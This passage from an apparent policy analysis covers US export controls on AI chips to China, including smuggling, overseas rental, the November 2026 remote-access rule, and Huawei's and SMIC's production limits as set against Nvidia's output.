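Estimates of smuggling are rough, since nobody involved reports the volumes. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide a fifth of China's compute, which would make smuggling only slightly less important than rental. Smugglers can also obtain recent chips. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300, which the company is not allowed to sell to China, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

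Trade figures don't separate smuggling from rental, because a server imported into Malaysia could be sent on to China or used there by Chinese customers remotely. As the United States tightened its export controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes the surge mainly to data centres that served Chinese customers remotely, and suggests that some of the chips probably went on to China.

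Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from sites in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed told NPR that its business is lawful and that outside lawyers are conducting an internal inquiry (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Singapore and Malaysia are also looking into whether servers that passed through Malaysia were then sent elsewhere.

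Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips. This should make smuggling harder, but tracking does not recover chips already in China, which can still be used to train models.

### Why rental was legal

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border. A Chinese developer that rents a cluster in Malaysia receives no hardware, but sends instructions and data to the chips and gets back the results. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

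In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule did not state whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it, and data-centre operators assumed it was not. Chinese companies could therefore apparently rent the best chips in most of the world, even though they could not buy them anywhere.

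The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how many each country could receive. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It instead warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies would count as a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A red flag obliges a seller to make enquiries, but the warning did not make renting illegal.

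On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary needs a licence to receive advanced chips, just as its parent does. But its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) also allowed legitimate data centres to keep using their existing chips "until further notice" and did not mention rental.

Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, while the others train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. An unnamed person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents its training compute and gives priority to overseas providers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times).

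### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", in mid-November 2026. Interim final rules are binding immediately, while the agency is still collecting comments. This one took effect on 19 November, with comments due in January.

The rule does not ban renting to Chinese companies, but suppliers need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and servers if they know that the equipment is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies from the restricted countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips.

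An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Reuters rounds this to 750. The allowance in the earlier Diffusion Rule also works out at about 15,800 TPP per chip. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) says the rule let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and Tom's Hardware gave that allowance as 1,700 chips. The new limit is less than half the old one, and it allows fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

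WilmerHale describes the 12 million limit as a total for all the restricted companies that a data centre serves, whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the computing power supplied to a single such company. If WilmerHale is right, a data centre with ten Chinese customers using 100 H100s each is over the limit. The word "aggregate" seems to favour WilmerHale's reading.

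**The headquarters test.** The rule covers any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such places, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is therefore covered. The rule also covers customers from elsewhere who train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. A start-up that moved its headquarters out of China and had no Chinese parent might pass the literal test. However, data centres are also expected to check whether Chinese persons own or control their customers, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) takes as a sign that BIS reads "ultimate parent" broadly.

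An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several sites that share work as a single pool, even if their only link is digital. But a developer could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and use them to run finished models or small experiments. The limit therefore constrains large training runs more than inference, because pretraining a flagship model requires thousands of chips in close communication, and connecting the sites would bring them back under the rule.

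If a data centre begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold after it has received its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Whoever holds the hardware must get the licence, even if somebody else imported it. American cloud companies are not exempt from this part of the rule.

A supplier must ask about the data centre's own customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This creates a sensible incentive, because an operator that keeps its customer list secret may be unable to buy chips.

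Exporters do not need a licence for computing power used only to rank, filter or suggest products and content, provided they report the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social networks use such recommendation systems, so ByteDance and Alibaba could plausibly benefit. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software.

Advanced chips now need a licence to enter, or change hands within, five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This applies whatever the chips' intended use. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American company can therefore keep building data centres in Malaysia without this licence, but it needs a separate licence to rent them to Moonshot above the threshold. The Commerce Department may add countries to the list.

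**Existing rentals.** Data centres that were already supplying "significant" computing power to restricted companies must have obtained a licence, not just applied for one, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. VOA reports that BIS confirmed this deadline in guidance of 1 December and said it would consider requests case by case.

BIS also offered a new reading of its 2023 rule, maintaining that the words "for an entity" always covered a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power. It urges companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that non-Chinese companies must make up 51% of their business. An operator that followed this instruction would satisfy BIS's reading of the 2023 rule but could easily break the new rule. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, Chinese customers using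 49% of the capacity would have 4,900 chips, more than six times the new rule's threshold.

### Will the rule hold?

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud services, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, and BIS then issued the rule although the bill has not become law.

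The new controls are probably easier to defend legally where they apply to hardware. BIS routinely licenses exports, and its regulations already treat a change in how a chip is used as a kind of transfer. The legal case looks weakest for the clause covering existing rentals, which Moonshot and others depend on today. That clause requires a data centre to get a licence even if it has received no new chips and has not changed its customers, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

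Operators may comply anyway. An operator without a licence could face restrictions on future exports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and few data centres can risk losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips to keep one customer. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions and new licence requirements.

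Enforcement still depends on foreign operators identifying their customers and reporting this information honestly. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, suggests middlemen could lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Renting through them would break the rule if the total were above the threshold, but BIS would have to discover the arrangement. In the short run, suppliers may do more than the rule requires. It only requires licences for the four Southeast Asian countries, but the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers there altogether.

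The politics are harder to forecast than the law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump to loosen chip sales to China. He resigned the week before the rule appeared, after reports about his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed whom US intelligence officials suspected of working for China. NPR had not verified the claims and found no evidence on whether she had influenced his lobbying. The reports made leniency towards China embarrassing just as the administration was deciding how to treat chip rental. That kind of pressure fades, and by late November Reuters was already calling Huang's resignation "short-lived".

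There are also signs of disagreement inside the government. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for an agency to describe its own regulation. WilmerHale takes this as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule. On the day of the announcement, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, during a fragile trade truce. Because BIS decides each licence individually, the administration could relax the policy as part of a trade deal without changing the rule.

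US chip export policy has changed repeatedly since early 2025, and there is little reason to expect it to settle. The government restricted the H20 and then relented, dropped the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply, and became willing to license H200s after previously refusing. Most of the pressure for stricter controls comes from Congress. Senators are considering proposals on licence reviews, chip tracking and allied controls, and the House passed a bill on remote access by a wide margin. But that bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to start again. Until Congress passes a law, it would be unwise to plan on the rule staying strict through the end of 2027.

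### First reports of delays

By early December the rule was about two weeks old, and the evidence of its effects consisted of statements and leaks.

| Claim | Who made it | Named? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 | Two people familiar with the matter | No | The Business Times |
| The rule could delay GLM-5.5 to early 2027 or later | One of those people | No | The Business Times |
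| Moonshot's gap between major releases could grow from 6 months to 12 or more | A person with knowledge of its operations | No | The Business Times |
| Kimi K4 could slip to about mid-2027 | The same person | No | The Business Times |
| Tencent's model training will slow and updates will come later | Martin Lau, Tencent's president | Yes | Hindustan Times |
| Alibaba's shortage of compute could worsen over two years | Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive | Yes | Hindustan Times |

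Z.ai's delay is weak evidence about the rule. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, and the rule took effect only on the 19th. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay so far partly on American developers' safeguards against distillation. In that account, the rule is only a possible cause of further delay. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, building on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

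Moonshot's case is more directly about chips. Reuters' source said the company expects a delay to mid-2027 if it loses all its overseas compute, and that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. But Moonshot may well keep some overseas compute under the rule, since BIS could grant some licences and smaller rentals need none. The company is also trying to rent more in Europe, according to a second unnamed person. The delay is therefore better treated as a bad outcome for Moonshot than as the most likely one. The threat has already had some effect. The Information reported that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot declined to comment on that report.

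A delay of this kind would show up in the capability lag. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally be due around January 2027. If K4 came out in July 2027 and was no better than it would have been in January, Moonshot's lag at release would be six months longer. The lag would grow by less if Moonshot used the extra time to improve the model. China's overall lag might not grow at all if DeepSeek or another developer released an equally good model in the meantime.

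The statements from Tencent and Alibaba deserve more weight because named executives made them, and Lau was speaking to financial analysts. They are also vaguer, and a chip shortage is a convenient explanation for slow progress. Both companies are better protected than the start-ups. They and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best domestic ones. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable businesses to fall back on, and they need new models to raise money. Ivan Su of the financial-services firm Morningstar calls stalling "an existential risk" for such companies.

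The rule's clearest effects should come later in 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation will hurt sooner, because they affect the post-training behind intermediate releases. He said limits on remote access will mainly affect the large pretraining runs that flagship models need. Steady minor Chinese releases this winter would therefore be little evidence of whether the rule is working. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, but he thinks the move to domestic hardware could leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions over time.

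## Chips made in China

If the rule on rented chips takes full effect in February 2027, Chinese developers will need many more chips from Chinese factories. The three most important companies are Huawei, which designs the Ascend, the leading Chinese AI chip; SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer that prints the circuits; and CXMT, the main domestic hope for the memory. Demand already exceeds what they can make. Huawei dropped plans to sell its new AI chips widely abroad because SMIC could not make enough even for Chinese customers, according to *Huawei не способна удовлетворить спрос даже внутри Китая* (2026), a Russian news report.

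### From wafer to finished chip

Manufacturers print many identical rectangles of circuitry, called dies, on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. They print with light, and shorter wavelengths give finer patterns. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China cannot buy. SMIC uses the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times with shifted patterns to get finer detail. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

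SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, since SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20% and Chinese EUV machines will probably arrive after 2030. Lee (2026) reported in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 found better density than before but still a large gap in efficiency.

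SMIC also has limited capacity to make advanced chips. Fifteen Chinese chip designers compete for this capacity, which the research firm SemiAnalysis put at nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). All of SMIC's factories together, including those for older chips, ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 (The Standard, *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*).

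Some dies on every wafer are faulty, and the share that works is the yield. If defects fall at random, then

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

so large dies suffer most. SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch's illustration assumes that 70% of the dies work for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same formula gives 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei therefore gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer with the smaller die. Real yields may be somewhat better, because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

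A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic dies and feed them data. In late 2024, just before the United States restricted HBM exports to China, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

CXMT is meant to replace it. In October 2026 Reuters reported that CXMT would start making HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, although only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, against about 70% at the South Korean leader SK Hynix (The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). Hindustan Times puts the usable share at one-fifth but calls the product HBM3, the generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. The two reports probably describe the same memory, since one of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed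 more like HBM3 in tests. A company would not normally start production at such a low yield, so the decision suggests that the shortage is severe.

The last step is packaging, which joins the logic dies and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. Epoch assumes that 80% of packages work. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, and today it limits output less than memory does. Packaging will matter more by 2028, because Huawei plans for the Ascend 970 to have four times the performance of the 950, and SMIC's denser process can supply only a small part of that gain. The rest must come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and a single bad joint can waste everything in the package.

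### The production arithmetic

The number of chips Huawei can finish is the smaller of two quantities:

- wafers × dies per wafer × logic yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip
- usable HBM ÷ HBM per chip

Multiplying the result by the performance of each chip gives the total compute. Suppose SMIC gives the Ascend 950 a fifth of its advanced capacity, or 120,000 wafers a year. (The fifth is illustrative.) About 143 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a wafer, and each chip has two. At a logic yield of 35%,

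120,000 × 143 × 0.35 × 0.8 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.4 million chips

Epoch estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 for 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each. Each Ascend 950 counts as roughly half of an Nvidia H100 because it performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second.

| Case | Chips the wafers allow | Chips the domestic HBM allows | Output in H100 equivalents |
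|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2.4 million | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Logic yield falls to 20% | 1.4 million | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Logic yield doubles to 70% | 4.8 million | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Usable HBM rises by half, as if its yield went from 20% to 30% | 2.4 million | 360,000 | 180,000 |
| Each chip carries 144 gigabytes | 2.4 million | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| Usable HBM rises tenfold | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |

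In this example, SMIC could double its yield without producing any more finished chips. Forecasters should therefore be wary of headlines about SMIC's yields until the memory supply has grown severalfold. In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck.

Huawei avoids part of the memory limit by making a second version of the 950, the 950PR, with slower memory. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends: 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 older 910Cs built mostly from the foreign stockpile, 240,000 of the faster 950DT with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. Together they are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The 950s with Chinese memory account for about 500,000 of those H100 equivalents, so more than two-fifths of the year's output by that measure depends on foreign memory.

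Epoch infers the slower memory partly from a purported photograph of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* describes a Huawei card built on the 950PR as carrying 112 gigabytes of HBM, designed by Huawei and made by an unnamed manufacturer. It also finds no confirmed HBM production at XMC. If the card's memory is HBM, someone in Huawei's supply chain is making or obtaining far more of it than Epoch thinks.

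It is also odd that so many reports blame SMIC, because at a 35% yield Epoch's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need only about 4,400 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. At a 10% yield they would need 15,600. Either SMIC's yields are far below 35%, or phone chips and other designers' chips use most of the wafers. According to Epoch, the 950PR needs no scarce HBM, so wafer supply could well limit its production.

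### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The best-known forecast comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its high case puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In its median case, Huawei's output is under 3% of Nvidia's and falls to 1% by 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) repeats the high-case figures as a plain prediction.

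| Assumption or result | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

McGuire took each chip's performance from the companies' published roadmaps. In both cases, he assumed that Huawei's production would be half 910Cs and half 950s in 2026, and all 950s in 2027. He assumed that each new Nvidia chip would make up 20% of the company's production in its first year and 80% in its second. Huawei's share falls even as its production doubles because, according to the roadmaps, Nvidia's best chip will go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

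McGuire's high case has held up better than the median. He described 800,000 chips in 2025 as twice the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000, according to The Decoder, and Epoch now estimates 800,000. For 2026, Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million is midway between McGuire's two cases. Measured against Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents, that gives Huawei a share of 3.8%, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. McGuire's 4%, which he meant as an upper bound, is therefore a good central estimate for 2026.

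Including other companies would lower the Chinese share slightly. McGuire estimates that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, might add 12% to Huawei's 2025 total, while Google's own chips would add 34% to Nvidia's.

Epoch expects Huawei to stay around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though the cause of the gap changes. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as CXMT expands, but its lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM grows from nearly three times to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which Epoch calls implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

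Forecasts of Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market sound far more favourable to China. Bernstein, a research firm, projects that domestic chips will account for 55% of the Chinese market by 2027, and also that Chinese capacity will exceed demand in 2028, according to Forkast. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, Hindustan Times reports. These shares can rise simply because the US and Chinese governments keep Nvidia out of the market, so even a 90% share is compatible with a severe shortage of chips.

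Bernstein's forecast of a surplus is harder to believe. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told reporters in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage from 2027 until the middle or second half of 2028, and that computing chips may stay scarce after that (Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC has been raising prices, so it benefits from talk of scarcity, but Zhao also knows what customers have ordered.

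ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* makes a more serious argument for higher output. It argues that SMIC could make millions of Ascends even with a yield of 20%, because Western companies still sell it advanced equipment. The arithmetic above supports this for the logic dies, but Huawei would still need to obtain enough memory.

### What large clusters gain and cost

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. On Epoch's figures, a CloudMatrix has the computing power of about 300 H100s. A rack of 72 chips with the average performance of Nvidia's 2026 production has about 280, so Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to reach roughly the same total.

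A large cluster also pools a lot of memory. Many current models are divided into "experts", and only a few of them process each piece of text. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves fewer for each chip to hold and run, which suits Huawei's hardware.

Linking chips across many racks takes more electricity and floor space and leads to more breakdowns. Links between racks need optical parts, which use more power and fail more often than the copper wires inside a rack. China has spare electricity, so the extra power use is less of a problem there than it would be in the United States. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips in 160 racks and covers about 1,000 square metres, according to Convequity's newsletter *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, which repeats Huawei's claims. The system uses about 114 times as many packaged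 chips as Nvidia's Rubin rack, and Huawei says it has 6.7 times the computing power.

CloudMatrix gives every chip a full-speed connection to every other, but Huawei can't do this for the 8,192 chips in a SuperPoD. Data crossing a SuperPoD passes through shared links that may be congested, so performance depends on software that keeps closely related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works. Large clusters also don't ease the chip shortage, because each SuperPoD takes 8,192 chips from the same limited supply. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027.

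### The software gap

Developers write AI programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, software tools that Nvidia has refined with its customers for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Software can affect performance as much as a new generation of chips. Epoch cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as much text per second with one program for running models as with another.

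McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C to be 60% as good as an H100 in practice, although its rated processing power is about 80% of the H100's. The weakness is most apparent in training. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and returned to Nvidia chips.

Huawei's chips are better suited to inference than to training because much of inference depends on how fast memory delivers data. The 950DT has about a seventh of the peak 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's B300 but half its memory bandwidth. DeepSeek disclosed that a Huawei chip earned 37% as much per hour as its competitor, which is consistent with this explanation because the figure falls between those two ratios.

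### Do the controls delay self-sufficiency or hasten it?

The strongest evidence that export controls have delayed Chinese chipmaking is SMIC's position. Beijing was spending heavily on chipmaking years before the controls began, as Anthropic points out, yet SMIC still has no EUV machines and about half of TSMC's density. Huawei's flagship chip also got worse after the company lost TSMC as a source of dies. The Ascend 950 has weaker specifications than the 910C, whose dies came largely from TSMC, which made some 2.9 million Ascend dies before the United States found out. The memory shortage also suggests that the controls caused delay, since ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* attributes CXMT's lag mainly to a lack of advanced equipment. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and lobbies for stricter controls, but this part of its case doesn't depend on its word.

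The other side argues that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia. SMIC's revenue rose 36% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes China's AI demand as a captive market for the company. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, according to the broker Everbright Securities, cited by Hindustan Times. Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips also find faults in CANN that Huawei can then fix. CXMT is selling memory that no buyer with access to SK Hynix's products would want, and it will learn from making that memory.

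The controls have also pushed Huawei towards methods they do not cover. It plans to stack logic dies to get around SMIC's density limit, mostly with tools that China can still import. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such tools, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But the first stacked Ascend is not due until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips.

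Both sides are partly right because they are mostly talking about different controls. Bans on selling finished chips and memory create demand for Chinese substitutes, while bans on selling machinery make those substitutes harder to produce. Through 2028 the second effect looks much stronger, since Chinese chipmakers have more orders than they can fill and extra demand adds little to production.

The "hasten" argument also depends on Chinese companies being free to buy Nvidia's chips if Washington allowed it. Beijing has in effect blocked the H200, so it would probably protect the domestic market whatever the United States did. Industry observers quoted in Global Times, a state newspaper, similarly say that substitution is now irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls. If so, whether the United States sells or withholds chips has little effect on how quickly China becomes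 self-sufficient. The learning that the controls force on Chinese companies could matter more in the longer run. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, conclude that China's ability to compete in total computing power will ultimately depend on a fully self-sufficient chip supply chain.

### Training on domestic chips, and why 2027 matters

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is still the clearest reported case of a large model trained wholly on Chinese chips. It shows that such training is possible, but other Chinese models have come closer to the American frontier. Among their developers, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, relies on rented chips abroad, and most of the others still use some Nvidia hardware. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the performance of models trained fully on domestic chips will be "the real benchmark going forward".

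The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because it should show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. A pretraining run uses thousands of chips together for weeks or months, and one failure can stop all of them until engineers restart the run from a saved copy. At the ratio of peak arithmetic above, matching 10,000 B300s would take about 67,500 Ascend 950s. If each Ascend failed as often as an Nvidia chip, the run would stop nearly seven times as often. Triolo also thinks much depends on how much Chinese developers can do with the Nvidia chips they already have.

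Several supplies run short at about the same time. Operators need licences for existing rentals by 17 February, and Epoch expects the foreign HBM to be gone by the start of the year. CXMT plans to expand its HBM3E production during 2027, but Epoch allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip, so chips that use memory started in the summer will reach data centres around the end of the year. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is not due until the fourth quarter. For most of 2027, a Chinese developer who wants to train a flagship model on domestic hardware will have to use the Ascend 950.

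## From national computing totals to the leading developers

Chinese developers use bought, smuggled, rented and domestic chips, so forecasters who compare the two countries have to count them all. The national total is a fair guide to how much AI a country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likens AI systems to remote employees and reasons that an economy's compute determines how many it can put to work. The total is a much worse guide to who will train the best model, because each developer has only part of it.

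### Counting the chips

The usual unit is the H100 equivalent, based on peak 8-bit speed. In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria used it in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* to count China's chips by source.

| Source of chips | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
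| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Company reports cover most legal purchases and Chinese production. For smuggling and rental, Zakaria ran many thousands of simulations, each drawing the unknowns at random from plausible ranges, and took the median. His colleague Nick Corvino separately estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The match may be partly luck, since Corvino says in ChinaTalk that his method involves much more guessing.

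China's official total for AI computing power at the end of 2025 was 1.59 million petaflops, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, about what an H100 performs in 16-bit arithmetic. The official total would therefore equal about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria counted inside China. But Global Times does not specify the arithmetic precision, and if the total refers to 8-bit operations, it represents only half as many chips.

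The H100-equivalent is a crude unit because it measures only processing performance. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the computing supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, treats that as a strong proxy for inference as well as training, but Nvidia's H20 doesn't fit this view well. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s, yet Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference because of its fast memory. Huawei's chips may fall short of their rated speed, in which case the unit overcounts them.

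Zakaria compares his total of 2.8 million with a world stock of 20 million. If the United States held all the rest, its advantage would be 17.2 ÷ 2.8, or about 6 to 1. The two ends of his range give ratios of about 3 to 1 and 10 to 1, so even this one careful count is compatible with most of the commonly cited ratios.

### The published ratios

Besides RAND and Dan Wang, four other sources give ratios that people quote. *Why America Wins* is by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Anthropic cites an unnamed study. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of press coverage, reports the Institute for Progress's figures. *China’s AI runs on American chips* is by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

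| Source | US to China | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | Advanced AI chips, apparently by location | 2024, expected to hold through 2027 |
| RAND | About 10 to 1 | Compute capacity | May 2025 |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | About 7 to 1 | Compute capacity, with no method given | November 2026 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | About 11 to 1 | Compute each side could use if Washington tightened its controls | Forecast, cited in May 2026 |
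| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | About 16 to 1 | Compute for training | 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours | About 50 to 1 | Compute produced, not held | 2026 |

AI Futures Project checked its shares against a survey that sorted more than 500 AI supercomputers by location. If it also counts chips by location, the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia are counted under the rest of the world, and the 5 to 1 ratio overstates the American advantage in computing power that developers can use.

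Wang's 7 to 1 survives a rough check. The Institute for Progress puts China's total at 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million that year. Adding those to the earlier world stock of 20 million and giving the United States everything that China lacks,

(20 + 23 − 4.6) ÷ 4.6 ≈ 8.3

Chips in other countries would lower this figure, and Google's and Amazon's own chips would raise it.

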